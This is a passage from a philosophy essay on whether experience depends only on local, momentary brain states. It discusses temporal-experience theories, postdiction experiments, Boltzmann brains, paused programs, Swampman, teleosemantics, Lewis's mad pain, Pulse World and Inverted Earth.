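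Interpretationists also support their view by pointing to how well experiences and behaviour fit together. Pain gives people a reason to avoid things, and people in pain do avoid things. Laws of nature could apparently have paired avoidance with pleasure instead, so the fit seems to need explaining. Philosophers call this the problem of psychophysical harmony. Interpretationists explain the fit by saying that experiences are assigned so as to produce it.

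Henry's behaviour and brain activity are the same beside the bomb as anywhere else. The best interpretation is therefore still that his tooth aches, so he has the toothache. If someone told him about the bomb, he would behave differently, but the best interpretation would then be that he is terrified as well as having a toothache. Sam presumably counts as being in pain just after t2, since he is grimacing and says that it hurts.

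The commentary acknowledges that some features of experience do not make anyone more rational. Seeing one shade of blue instead of a slightly different one usually gives a person no better reason for anything. A person who saw all colours inverted might be just as rational as everyone else. The commentary suggests that one of the interpretations might be selected at random, with better ones more likely to be selected, and that this idea suits dualists best.

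Interpretationism preserves the bystander's experience, but it gives little support to the view that experience depends only on local conditions. The best interpretation of Sam at t2 may depend on what he does in the following minute. If he laughs and explains that he was practising a grimace for a play, the simplest rational interpretation may be that he felt no pain at t2. One can limit the interpretation to his brain activity at t2, but a few milliseconds of neural activity by themselves may give little basis for calling anything rational.

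### Silent neurons and disabled neurons

Supporters of integrated information theory accept what Antony found incredible. On their theory, a silent neuron can contribute to an experience if it is able to fire, but not if it has been disabled. Disabling silent neurons can therefore change an experience even if every other neuron behaves as before. A functionalist who considers only actual causes would expect no change, while one who relies on dispositions might expect a change if the disabled neurons were part of the relevant functional role.

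When a woman looks at a grey photograph, any neurons in her visual cortex that respond only to colour are silent. According to integrated information theory, their silence could be part of how the photograph looks to her, because they could fire but don't. If a drug disabled them, the photograph might look different to her, even though the drug had stopped no impulses.

INTREPID is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what would count for and against each. It set out to compare integrated information theory with theories on which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input. One of the disputed predictions concerns the difference between inactive and inactivated neurons. The difficulties below face any experiment of this kind, regardless of INTREPID's findings.

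To test whether inactive neurons matter, researchers find neurons that are silent while a subject perceives a certain stimulus, disable them on some trials but not others, and compare what the subject perceives. In animals they can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that carry light-sensitive proteins. But cortical neurons are rarely completely silent, so disabling them usually removes some impulses. Some methods also work by exciting inhibitory neurons, which adds activity. In either case, a change in perception might be due to the change in activity.

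If researchers solved these problems and disabled only neurons that were really silent and would have stayed silent, nothing else in the brain would change, including the activity that controls speech and movement. The woman would describe the photograph in the same words whether or not it looked different to her, just as Sam grimaces whether or not he is still in pain. If her description did change, activity somewhere in her brain must have changed too, and supporters of other theories could say that this change had altered her experience.

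Researchers could wait and ask her afterwards to compare the photograph with one she saw while the neurons were working. But she might need the disabled neurons to make the comparison, so a mistake could come from faulty judgement rather than a different experience. The result could still shift opinion. Suppose disabling almost silent neurons consistently made people report large changes of just the kind that integrated information theory predicts, with no measurable change in activity beforehand. The theory's rivals would then have to appeal to undetected activity. If people reported no change, the theory's supporters could answer that the reports could not have reflected one, but they could then no longer use the experiment to test the theory.

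## Whether an experience can be fixed by an instant

Functionalists who think an experience depends only on actual causes have to allow time for those causes to have effects, and almost no neuron in Henry's brain affects another within a billionth of a second. So choosing which region of space counts as local to his toothache doesn't settle how short a time the local conditions can cover, or whether a single instant would be enough.

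### What an instantaneous state includes

A photograph of a billiard table shows the position of every ball at one instant, but not which balls are moving. In classical physics, the positions and momenta (mass times velocity) of the balls together determine what happens next, provided nothing interferes. Physicists therefore include both in the state of a system at an instant.

It is less clear that velocity really belongs to an instant. Meyer, in *Infinitesimal Action*, gives the standard definition, which takes the average velocity over shorter and shorter intervals around a time *t*. If *x* is the object's position, then

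v(t) = the limit of [x(t + h) − x(t)] / h as h shrinks to zero.

So the velocity at *t* depends on where the object is just before and just after *t*. Arntzenius (2000), in *Are There Really Instantaneous Velocities?*, compares three responses. On the "at-at" theory, to move is just to be at different places at different times, and nothing has a velocity at an instant considered alone. On the "impetus" theory, velocity is a further property of an object at an instant, and it causes the object's later changes of position. On the third, there are no instants. Some object that the at-at theory leaves too little in an instant to determine the future, but McCoy (2018), in *On Classical Motion*, defends the theory against this objection. Harrington (2008), in *Instants and Instantaneous Velocity*, argues that the puzzle arises because "instant" can mean either an atom of time with no duration or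 the boundary between two durations, and that velocity is well defined only for boundaries.

This dispute makes little practical difference to Henry. Even if velocity requires a surrounding interval, that interval can be arbitrarily short, and a billionth of a second is far too short for a nerve impulse. A snapshot can therefore include velocities without including any noticeable stretch of brain activity.

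Neurons raise a similar problem about rates of change. During an impulse, the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises past −20 millivolts and falls past it again about a millisecond later. A record of the voltage at one instant can't distinguish the two. But the neuron's state includes more than its voltage. Open sodium channels push the voltage towards about +50 millivolts, which is 70 above its present value, and open potassium channels push it towards about −80, which is 60 below. If we ignore other currents, the voltage therefore changes at a rate proportional to

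70 × (sodium conductance) − 60 × (potassium conductance),

where conductance measures how easily current flows through the open channels. If the conductances are 10 and 1 on the way up, the result is +640. If they are 1 and 10 on the way down, it is −530. Whether the voltage is rising depends on which channels are open, and this depends on the shapes of certain proteins at that instant. So a sufficiently detailed photograph of the neuron's molecules would generally show the direction of change, even though a photograph of a billiard ball doesn't.

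### Containing an experience and fixing one

Even a complete instantaneous state might be related to an experience in different ways:

- **An instant contains an experience.** Everything that Henry's toothache consists of at 12:05 is present at 12:05.
- **An instant fixes an experience that takes time.** The toothache lasts 300 milliseconds, say, but given the state of his brain at the start, no other experience could have followed.
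- **Only an interval fixes an experience.** Two brains could be in the same state at 12:05 and differ in what they experience then, because different things happen to them in the next fraction of a second.

The claim that an instant fixes a longer experience is easy to defend in classical physics, but it does little to establish when the experience occurs. The physical state of Henry and his surroundings at breakfast also fixes his toothache at 12:05, but the toothache does not occur at breakfast.

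The claim also holds only if the physical conditions cover a large region. Light travels 90,000 kilometres in 300 milliseconds, so guaranteeing that nothing will interrupt the toothache requires specifying the state of everything within that distance. The present state of Henry's brain alone determines at most what he will experience if nothing disturbs it. Shiller's bomb could destroy his brain a millisecond later with no difference in its present state. If the laws of physics are partly random, even an undisturbed brain may have several possible futures.

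### Three accounts of experienced change

The main dispute is whether an instant contains an experience or whether only an interval fixes one. Philosophers have approached this question by asking how we experience change. Suppose Henry's toothache throbs. He seems to feel the ache swell, which is more than having a mild ache and then a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* sorts explanations of such experiences into cinematic, retentional and extensional accounts.

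On the cinematic account, Henry has a rapid series of momentary or very brief experiences, each of a single level of pain. None of them is an experience of swelling. Philippe Chuard, who defends this account, argues that we only seem to experience change directly. He attributes this appearance to the gradual differences between successive experiences, our memories of the earlier ones and our failure to notice small gaps. The account's main attraction is that it explains how we perceive time without a special kind of experience.

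Barry Dainton objects with a case in which five people stand beside a tennis match with their eyes closed, and each opens their eyes for a moment, one after another. This gives five successive experiences of the match, but nobody experiences movement. Chuard can answer that a single person would also remember the earlier views. However, memories are usually much fainter than perceptions, and seeing a ball fly past doesn't seem like seeing a still ball while remembering it elsewhere. The comparison with cinema doesn't help, because film audiences don't experience the separate frames as still pictures.

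Robin Le Poidevin suggests how a momentary experience could include motion. After someone stares at a waterfall, the bank beside it seems to move upwards without getting any higher. The brain may therefore register motion separately from change of position. Critics reply that even this motion seems to last for some time.

The retentional account also places experiences in single moments, but it allows their contents to cover an interval. According to Edmund Husserl, each moment of consciousness includes an impression of what is happening now, "retentions" of what has just happened and some anticipation of what comes next. At 12:05 Henry feels his present ache and is also aware of the milder one as just past. He can experience the change because both levels are present to him at once. Geoff Lee adds an argument from psychology that the brain can use information about a recent event only if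 some trace of it exists now.

Many retentionalists argue that a representation need not share the features of what it represents, just as the word "red" can be printed in black. A momentary brain state could then represent a second of swelling pain. But we would then be wrong about our own experience, because what seems to take a second would take almost no time. Retentionalists also still have to explain how a retention differs from an ordinary memory.

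Supporters of both accounts often use "moment" to mean a short interval. Lee identifies experiences with neural processes, which always take some time, but holds that these experiences are not made up of shorter ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters of integrated information theory also divide experience into separate snapshots of about 100 milliseconds. If they are right, one millisecond of Henry's brain activity contains no experience, because it is only about a hundredth of the process that makes up one.

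On the extensional account, the experience of an ache swelling for half a second itself lasts half a second. In 1897, Stern rejected as "a dogma" the assumption that only simultaneous contents can belong to one whole of consciousness. Bertrand Russell later suggested how such experiences could make up a continuous stream. If three short sounds, A, B and C, follow one another, a listener may hear A and B together and B and C together, but not A and C. The two experiences overlap at B, so the listener hears it only once.

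This account agrees best with how experience seems, since the swelling of the ache seems to last as long as it does. But it is hard to say what joins the parts, because the milder ache is over when the ache reaches its peak. Simon Prosser says he can't tell what it would be like for two experiences at different times to be joined, unless short-term memory had simply retained the earlier one.

Extensionalists can still say that Henry is in pain at 12:05. Ian Phillips and Matthew Soteriou hold that what someone experiences at an instant depends on what they experience over an interval around it. Pain at an instant would then resemble velocity, which is standardly defined in terms of an object's positions at nearby times. It would also resemble waltzing. A couple may be waltzing at 12:05, but only because of their steps before and after, so a couple who just hold the same pose for a photographer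 are not waltzing.

All these arguments rely mainly on changing experiences, so they provide less evidence about a steady ache, which might be complete at every moment even if a throb is not. The accounts may also differ less than they seem to. In *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, Hoerl finds it surprisingly hard to say exactly what distinguishes the cinematic account.

### Later stimuli and earlier experiences

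Psychologists have found many cases in which a stimulus seems to change how people experience an earlier one. *Postdiction*, a review of these effects, puts the usual limit at 100 to 200 milliseconds. *The unconscious lag between reality and conscious perception* (Michel, 2020) describes a very short example, colour fusion. If a green disk appears for 20 milliseconds and a red disk then replaces it for another 20, people see one yellowish disk.

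In the colour phi experiments, which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published in 1976, a red spot appeared briefly and then a green spot appeared a short distance away. People reported a single spot that moved and abruptly turned green about halfway across. *The Logic of Appearance* gives the timings as flashes of about 150 milliseconds with gaps of about 50, so the green spot appeared about 200 milliseconds after the red one. The visual system can't have had any information about the green spot's colour or position before that spot appeared, yet people reported seeing the colour change before the moving spot reached its second position.

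Touch produces a similar effect. In one version of the "cutaneous rabbit", a device taps someone's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. People feel evenly spaced taps, as if a small animal were hopping up the arm. They feel the second tap above the wrist, although it was at the wrist. If the device taps only the wrist, they feel all five taps there.

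Experiments with streams of lines suggest that the visual system can combine stimuli over much longer periods. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a line in the middle of a screen, followed by pairs of lines on either side that seemed to spread outwards. In some trials the lower half of the first line was slightly to the left or right of the upper half. The later lines kept people from seeing the first one, but its offset made the later, straight lines look offset. If a later line had the opposite offset, the two offsets cancelled and the lines looked straight. People couldn't report the separate offsets even when they tried.

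The offsets combined for up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. Michel adds that people can't tell the direction of the first offset if an opposite offset appears 450 milliseconds later, but can if it appears about 500 milliseconds later. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also found that offsets close together in space and time don't combine if they fall in different windows. This is hard to explain if the visual system simply averages over the recent past.

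In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) conclude from such results that perception has two stages. The brain processes stimuli continuously and unconsciously for a substantial time, and then produces a separate conscious percept. As Michel describes their view, each percept covers the whole stream of lines and assigns a time to each event in it, which brings the theory close to the retentional account. On this view, nothing is conscious between percepts, so many snapshots of a fully awake brain would contain no experience.

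A later paper, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, attributes the window's length to how much the visual system has to process. This seems to count against Michel's suggestion that the window closes once the system has enough information for its task. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that showing another object, such as a ring, during the stream didn't stop the offsets from combining.

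These experiments provide good evidence that the brain combines stimuli over hundreds of milliseconds, but weaker evidence about when experience begins. A fastball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. If conscious vision takes 400, the batter swings before consciously seeing the ball leave the pitcher's hand. In the comments on Michel's post, a reader suggests instead that people do have earlier experiences, but later ones overwrite them before they can be reported. Michel answers that people fail to identify the first offset even when they have to choose between left and right, a stricter test than describing what they saw. But they choose after the second offset has appeared, so forgetting an earlier experience could also explain their failure. *Invisibility and interpretation*, an earlier review, reports that magnetic stimulation of the brain puts the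 start of consciousness no earlier than 420 milliseconds. That conclusion also assumes that what people can later report is a guide to what they experienced.

### Revised experience or revised memory

In 1992 the philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne described two ways to explain colour phi. On the revised-memory reading, which they call Orwellian, the observer experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, but the brain almost immediately replaces the memory of them with a false memory of a moving spot. On the revised-experience reading, which they call Stalinesque after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the experience until it has registered the green spot and filled in the motion. The observer then experiences a moving spot and remembers it correctly.

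Asking people to press a button as soon as they experience red would not settle whether the experience is delayed. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press equally quickly whether or not a green spot followed, and too quickly to have waited 200 milliseconds first. Supporters of revised memory would conclude that people experience red before green appears. Their opponents can answer that the brain detected red unconsciously and started the button press before the person experienced red.

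Suppose that two observers' brains are in exactly the same state 175 milliseconds after the red spot appears, when the spot has gone and the screen is blank. Twenty-five milliseconds later, a green spot appears on one observer's screen, while the other's stays blank. If the brain revises memories, both observers may already have experienced a still red spot by 175 milliseconds, and one is about to forget it. If the brain delays experience, neither has experienced the spot yet. The two accounts differ on what the observers have experienced by that time, but on both, the state of their brains at 175 milliseconds can fix whatever they are experiencing then. Neither account requires an experience to depend on the future.

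On Phillips's extensional account, the basic unit of experience can last several hundred milliseconds, and events later in the unit may be relevant to what someone experiences earlier in it. So the two observers could have different experiences at 175 milliseconds even though their brains are still exactly alike. No signal travels backwards in time, just as none travels back to a gunshot when later events make it the start of a war. But critics who deny that idle brain tissue can affect how a toothache feels will presumably find it even harder to accept that a green light can affect an experience that occurs before the light comes on.

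Extensionalists can avoid this by accepting a delay. Dainton suggests that the visual system may select one version of events before producing any experience. Rick Grush, a retentionalist, objects that every sense would then always have to delay experience in case something relevant came next. On his theory, the second tap of the cutaneous rabbit first feels as if it is at the wrist. The brain then revises its estimate of where the taps were, and people report only the revised version.

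Dennett and Kinsbourne think there is no fact about which reading is right. Supporters of both can agree about every event in the brain and every word the observer says, and disagree only about which events count as conscious. The observer can't settle it either, because a revised experience and a revised memory would seem the same afterwards. But there may be a fact even if nobody can discover it. Their stronger reason is that they know of no place or stage in the brain where arriving information becomes conscious. Someone who thinks seeing red is a particular neural process would reject this reason, since that process has a definite beginning. The colour phi reports can't show whether they are right.

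In *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx, Cleeremans and Marinazzo (2021) simulated small networks of artificial neurons and found colour phi in one that nobody had trained to produce it. The effect could simply result from how networks of neurons process signals, and they suggest it may have nothing to do with consciousness in particular. Their result explains how a brain could produce the report, but it is compatible with either reading.

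### A brain that exists for a fraction of a second

Suppose particles in empty space came together by chance to form an exact duplicate of Henry's brain at 12:05, and the duplicate fell apart a tenth of a second later. Physicists call such a duplicate a Boltzmann brain. Saad notes in *Lessons from the Void* that some physical theories predict that almost all the brains in the universe are Boltzmann brains. The duplicate's lack of a past is a separate problem from its short life.

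If an experience can occur in an instant, the duplicate has a toothache. On the retentional account, it may even feel a throb that seems to have begun before the duplicate existed. If experiences come in units of 100 milliseconds, the duplicate has time for only one, and may have none if it forms partway through a unit. On the two-stage theory, the duplicate may exist only during unconscious processing and so experience nothing, but if it forms just before a percept, it might see a whole stream of lines that never appeared on any screen. On the extensionalist view, it can feel pain for at most a tenth of a second, which may be too short to feel like a throb.

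Functionalists disagree about whether an instant is long enough for an experience. Those who rely on dispositions can agree with Block that a system can have the right dispositions even for an instant. They have to consider what the system would do in ordinary surroundings, since it would do almost nothing in empty space. Those who rely on actual causes have to deny that an instant is enough. Maudlin's claim that experience depends on the activity going on at the time has a similar consequence, because any activity takes at least a little time.

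Physicists often reject theories that predict many Boltzmann brains. Saad argues that these theories have unacceptable consequences only under certain philosophical assumptions, and he uses a form of phenomenal externalism to avoid those consequences. Requiring an experience to last a minimum time would not be enough to avoid them, because chance could also produce brains that lasted for several seconds, although more rarely.

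### A process that stops for a year

Brain activity can stop almost completely and then resume. Before certain operations on the aorta, surgeons cool a patient to around 18°C until the brain's electrical activity disappears, and then stop the circulation for up to about half an hour. Patients can wake with their memories intact, so memories don't require continuous activity. But cooling takes many minutes, so it can't show what would happen if brain activity stopped in the middle of a single experience.

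A computer can stop between any two steps. Suppose computationalists are right and a program produces a 300-millisecond toothache in 1,000 steps. An operator pauses the program after step 500, and the machine stores its exact state. A year later the operator resumes the program, which runs the remaining steps and outputs a report of a toothache with no sign of a gap.

If each instantaneous state contains an experience, a machine paused for a year during a toothache might seem to have the toothache all year. A defender of this view could say that the paused machine lacks something the running one has, as a ball at rest lacks the momentum of a moving ball. But many processors work in clocked steps, and parts of their circuits settle into steady voltages before the next tick, so an ordinary run includes many extremely short pauses. If a steady state can contain an experience for a billionth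 of a second, it is hard to see why it would stop containing one after a second or a year. If a steady state can't contain an experience, the experience must depend on the changes between steady states.

In an online discussion, *Is this a claim that a Boltzmann-style brain-instance is not “really” conscious?*, one participant thinks it matters that some systems have an "unambiguous start and stop" in each cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting, and doubts that human brains do. But if Herzog and colleagues are right that percepts are separate, human experience also starts and stops, even though the processing beneath it is continuous.

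Suppose instead that the toothache takes all 1,000 steps. The usual definitions of running a program don't mention speed, so computationalists can say that the year-long pause makes no difference, and that the two halves of one brief toothache happen a year apart. Someone who finds this unbelievable could require each step to follow the last within a certain time. But then running the program slowly enough would remove the toothache without changing any step or anything the machine reports.

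The operator might also never resume the program. If only the whole run amounts to a toothache, then the first 500 steps were part of a toothache only if someone presses a key a year later. A computationalist can avoid this by saying that the first 500 steps already produced some pain. But the same question then arises for the first 50 steps and the first five, so the computationalist has to say how few steps are enough to produce any pain.

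## Whether experience depends on the distant past

The chance duplicate of Henry's brain that forms in empty space and falls apart a tenth of a second later may not last long enough to have an experience. On some theories, it would have no experiences even if it lasted for years, because it has no past.

Past events cause experiences. Henry has a toothache because he avoided dentists for ten years. But those years seem to matter only because of the state they left his tooth and nerves in. If his tooth and nerves had got into exactly the same state overnight, the tooth would presumably hurt just as much. By contrast, a forger's perfect copy of a 1921 coin would not be a 1921 coin, because coming from the mint in that year is part of being one.

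Some phenomenal externalists think experiences resemble the coin in this respect, while others appeal only to present surroundings. Their opponents, phenomenal internalists, hold that exact duplicates always have the same experiences, at least if the same laws of nature apply to both.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson published the best-known case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles there, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

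Davidson claimed that Swampman can't recognize anyone, because he has never met anyone, and can't mean anything by the word "house", because he didn't learn it in circumstances that would give it a meaning. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all. He allowed that an artificial or accidental creature could eventually think, but only after it had time to acquire a suitable history. He acknowledged that Stich had used a very similar example, the replica who only seems to remember the Watergate hearings.

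These claims concern thought and language, where they are fairly easy to accept. It is much harder to believe that he would feel nothing if he hit his thumb with a hammer.

Davidson used Swampman to argue that thought depends on history, but most later philosophers have used him to argue the opposite. Their main target is teleosemantics, which, according to *What really lives in the swamp* (2025), is the view that something is a representation only if it has a certain sort of selection history. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, describes the usual objection as the claim that a creature could have mental representations without any history of natural selection.

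### From function to experience

Teleosemantics is a theory of what mental states represent. To get from there to a theory of experience, externalists add the claim that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An experience has its character because of what it represents. Seeing a tomato represents something red and round at a certain place, and a toothache perhaps represents damage to a tooth.
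2. A brain state represents a property because it has the function of tracking that property, as a fuel gauge has the function of tracking the amount of petrol in the tank.
3. A brain state has this function because of its history, usually because tracking the property helped the creature's ancestors to survive.
4. Swampman's brain states have no such history, so they represent nothing.
5. So Swampman has no experiences, although his brain is exactly like Davidson's.

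By the same reasoning, a duplicate whose ancestors evolved in different conditions might have experiences of a different kind.

Externalists appeal to functions in step 2 because experiences can be wrong. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank because its function is to show how much petrol there is. Similarly, someone who hallucinates a tomato is in a state whose function is to track red, round things, even though none is present.

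The philosopher Adam Pautz is an internalist, but in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* he develops what he considers the best argument against internalism. It starts from the fact that an experience of a tomato matches the world only if something round is there, though nothing in the brain needs to be round. Suppose that the relevant part of the brain forms by chance in an otherwise empty universe. Internalists must say that it has the same experience. But nothing round has ever affected it, so it is hard to say what makes this an experience of something round rather than something square. An internalist might answer that the brain state would track round things if someone attached it to a human body. However, it would track square things if someone connected it differently.

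Externalists can explain the connection with roundness by tracking, which is an ordinary physical relation. Internalists apparently have to accept a relation between brains and shapes that they can't analyse in physical terms. Pautz accepts this and suggests that certain brain states simply ground the experience of certain shapes, though he concedes that this leaves many connections unexplained. He also mentions a way to resist the argument. Relativity and quantum mechanics lead Chalmers to suspect that nothing in the physical world has quite the roundness we seem to see. If so, no brain can have come to represent that roundness by tracking it.

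Externalists disagree about what tracking requires, and therefore about whether Swampman has experiences. In Fred Dretske's historical version, published in 1995, a state represents red if evolution gave it the function of tracking red and the creature's other mental processes have the right sort of access to it. On this view Swampman has no experiences, which Dretske accepted.

Michael Tye at first defined what a state tracks as what it covaries with in optimal conditions. This allows Swampman to see the swamp, because his brain can respond to green leaves whether or not he had ancestors. But it isn't clear which conditions are optimal for a creature that was neither designed nor selected. Pautz remarks in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism* that the standard theories of representation all settle such questions by looking to the past or the future. He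 reports that Tye adopted a historical theory like Dretske's in 2012.

William Lycan defended externalism in *The case for phenomenal externalism* (2001). Externalism alone doesn't determine whether Swampman has experiences, since the relevant external facts could all be present ones. According to Pautz, Lycan noted that an externalist might treat some experiences of one's own body, such as headaches, as intrinsic. On that view, Swampman could have a headache as soon as he formed but might still have no visual experiences. Henry's toothache could then depend only on local conditions even if his experience of the dentist's lamp does not.

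### Whether the result is absurd

Many philosophers consider the conclusion about Swampman absurd enough to refute any theory that implies it. Terry Horgan and John Tienson describe it as self-evident that experience is intrinsic. Dretske and Tye acknowledged the appeal of this intuition but replied that similar ones are often wrong. For example, the intuition that any exact duplicate of a heart is a heart is wrong if being a heart requires an evolved function, since a duplicate that formed by chance in a swamp would lack one.

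Pautz thinks they conceded too much. Euclid believed that we see things by rays that leave our eyes and land on them. On that theory, two people whose heads are exactly alike can have different visual experiences because their rays land on differently shaped objects. The theory is false, but nobody rejects it as absurd on the ground that experience must be intrinsic, and surveys suggest many people still believe something like it. Pautz concludes that internalism about experience is not obviously true. He suspects philosophers find it obvious because they have known since childhood that the brain is involved in seeing.

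Some internalists argue instead that we can at least imagine a brain in a vat that tracks nothing and still has experiences. Pautz replies that we can just as easily imagine the experiences without the neural states that internalists identify with them. A physicalist who dismisses the second act of imagination can't rely on the first.

He finds phenomenal localism more convincing as an intuition against Dretske. This is the claim that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the state of the whole universe during that period. Euclid's theory is consistent with it, but Dretske's is not. Suppose the universe came into existence ten seconds ago in the state it was actually in then. On Dretske's theory, people looking at tomatoes during those ten seconds experience nothing. Or suppose the present is exactly as it is, but evolution selected the brain state we have when we look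 at tomatoes because it tracked green. On Dretske's theory, tomatoes then look green. Traffic lights do work this way, because a red light could have meant "go" if the conventions had been different.

Externalists can explain why this seems wrong. We can tell what we are feeling without investigating the past, so we assume that the past has nothing to do with it. But someone can know that a thing is of a certain kind without knowing everything that this involves. Pautz gives the example of his three-year-old daughter, who could recognize a heart without knowing anything about evolution.

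This shows how the intuition could be mistaken, but gives little reason to think it is. The comparison with hearts is also limited, because the history of the chance-formed lump of muscle affects only what we call it. If a surgeon transplanted it into a patient, it would pump blood as well as any heart. But when we ask whether Swampman's thumb hurts, we don't seem to be asking what to call the state of his brain.

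### Creatures without the right ancestors

Some supporters of teleosemantics, including Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau, deny that Swampman counts against their theory. They argue that the theory is about representations in real organisms, so an imaginary creature doesn't refute it, just as an imaginary liquid that looks like water doesn't refute chemistry. *What really lives in the swamp* answers that Swampman works as an illustration, and that its reasoning resembles that of some cognitive science experiments. Used this way, the case doesn't depend on the assumptions that the standard objections attack.

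Peters argues that the objection can be made using only organisms that actually exist, and that it then also threatens theories that explain the character of experience by what it represents. Some real creatures have a new ability that was not selected for. In 2007, for example, geneticists reported that they had given mice a human gene for a light-sensitive pigment that mice lack. Some of these mice could tell apart colours that ordinary mice confuse. No mouse had ever survived because it could see this difference, so if steps 1 to 3 are right, the difference should not show up in the new mice's experience.

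Externalists can reply that mice already had a visual system with the general function of tracking differences in colour, and the new pigment only gave that system more information. In the same way, a new fuel gauge can read a level that no tank has reached before. But this reply requires functions general enough to cover properties that no ancestor tracked, and externalists then have to say how general a function can be. If it is too general, it no longer determines which shade a state represents. In any case, the mice can't report whether the colours look different to them, and behavioural tests show only that they discriminate between the colours.

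### Pain in a population

David Lewis made pain depend on something outside the sufferer for a different reason. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he describes a man whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his mind to mathematics instead of making him groan. Lewis was confident that such a man is possible, and equally confident that there could be a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but a different physical basis. The first case is a problem for functionalists, because the man's state doesn't play the role of pain, and the second is a problem for identity theorists, because the Martian lacks the right neural state.

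Lewis proposes that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in its population. The madman has the neural state that makes other people groan, and the Martian has the state that makes other Martians groan, so both are in pain. But this means that two exact duplicates can differ. If the madman's duplicate belonged to a population in which the same neural state usually made people drink, the duplicate would be thirsty. Lewis held that having a pain and feeling one are the same thing, so on his view the duplicates would also feel different.

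On Lewis's view, pain depends on what happens in other people, whether in the past or now. It doesn't require a history of natural selection, so Lewis, unlike Dretske, can allow that Swampman feels pain. Lewis thought the relevant population might be us, since the concept of pain is ours. If so, Swampman's thumb does hurt, because he has the state that plays the role of pain in us.

Aranyosi (2013), in *Toward a Well-Innervated Philosophy of Mind*, calls Lewis's solution ad hoc. If Henry were the last man on Earth, it would be strange for his pain to depend on how similar brains used to work in other people. A madman who was the only member of his species would have no population to make his state a pain, so Lewis had to deny that such a case is possible.

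Aranyosi himself thinks the madman isn't in pain. He thinks a pain is a state of the entire nervous system, including the nerves in the limbs and organs, and moderate exercise doesn't excite the nerves that detect damage. On this view, whether someone is in pain depends on the state of their body, with no need to refer to a population. The view is difficult to reconcile with some operations on patients with epilepsy, in which surgeons electrically stimulate a small part of the insula and the patient sometimes feels pain in a hand that nothing has touched.

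### Two brains between pulses

In *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, Fisher (2007) tries to show that internalism is untenable even for ordinary creatures with ordinary histories. He imagines a planet called Pulse World, which orbits a star that hits it with a pulse of radiation 100 times a second. Its inhabitants, the Pulselings, have brains much like ours but very different bodies. They evolved with the pulses, whose effects on their neurons enable them to drive cars and study philosophy. Without the pulses they could not think coherently, and neither could we if we were exposed to them.

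In a thought experiment, Paula, a Pulseling, is driving along a highway, giddy with excitement and enjoying the wind through her tentacles. On Earth, Edna is playing the saxophone to an audience and nervously expects it to squeak. At a certain moment between two pulses, their brains are exactly alike. Fisher thinks their minds obviously differ, and concludes that what is in someone's head at a moment doesn't determine what they are experiencing.

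Fisher explains how the pulses could have this effect. Suppose that a neuron in Edna's brain fires only if it receives signals from two other neurons. If a pulse regularly supplied some of the stimulation, a signal from either one would make it fire. Enough changes of this kind, each suited to the particular neuron, would turn one control system into another. Fisher admits that real radiation might kill neurons before it did this, but says he needs only the bare possibility. He also describes a more realistic version, in which the heads contain silicon circuits, and radio receivers switch the current to different pathways when the pulses arrive.

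An internalist could say that the Pulselings don't really think, because the pulses interfere too much with their brains. Fisher replies that we then couldn't explain their cars and highways. Our own brains also need help from outside, such as oxygenated blood. If physicists discovered that the Sun had been sending pulses that human thought relied on, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever thought.

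The remaining external facts that could explain the difference between Edna and Paula are their surroundings and their histories. To choose between them, Fisher imagines that someone removes both brains between two pulses and puts them in identical vats. He relies on a principle he calls mental inertia, which says that changes outside a head don't significantly affect a mind until they change something inside the head. So Paula is still enjoying her drive and Edna is still worrying about her saxophone. Since their brains and surroundings are now alike, only their histories could explain the difference.

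Fisher's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that a momentary state fixes an experience. But only 10 milliseconds pass between pulses, and many of the theories of timing discussed above say an experience requires longer than that. If an experience takes 100 milliseconds, about ten pulses hit Paula in that time and none hit Edna, so their brain activity differs at some points during the experience. Fisher could make the pulses less frequent. But if they came a minute apart, Paula's brain would do exactly what Edna's does for most of that minute, and it would be much less obvious that Paula was enjoying the wind.

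The case also doesn't show how far back the relevant history goes. The pulse a few milliseconds ago is enough to distinguish Paula from Edna. Fisher says that in similar cases we might have to look further back, perhaps to a creature's ancestors, because only they determine which processes are normal for its brain. Shiller's problem about which conditions count as normal applies here too.

### Inverted Earth

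If experience depended on surroundings, it could apparently change without anyone noticing. Block developed this objection in the 1990s with a story about Inverted Earth, where everything has the opposite colour to its counterpart here. The sky is yellow, but the people call it "blue". Scientists drug you, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes and take you there. When you wake up, the two inversions cancel out and the sky looks the same as before.

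At first you are wrong about the colour of the sky. But after decades there, your word "blue" presumably means what your neighbours mean by it, and your brain state has tracked yellow for most of your life. If what a state represents depends on what it tracks, your experience of the sky now represents yellow. Yet the sky has looked the same to you all along. Block concluded that what an experience is like can't consist in what it represents.

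A historical externalist can reply that your brain state still has the function of tracking blue, however long you live under a sky of another color, because your ancestors evolved under a blue one. Since the function stays the same, so does the experience. This is an advantage of theories that appeal to the distant past over theories that appeal to present surroundings.

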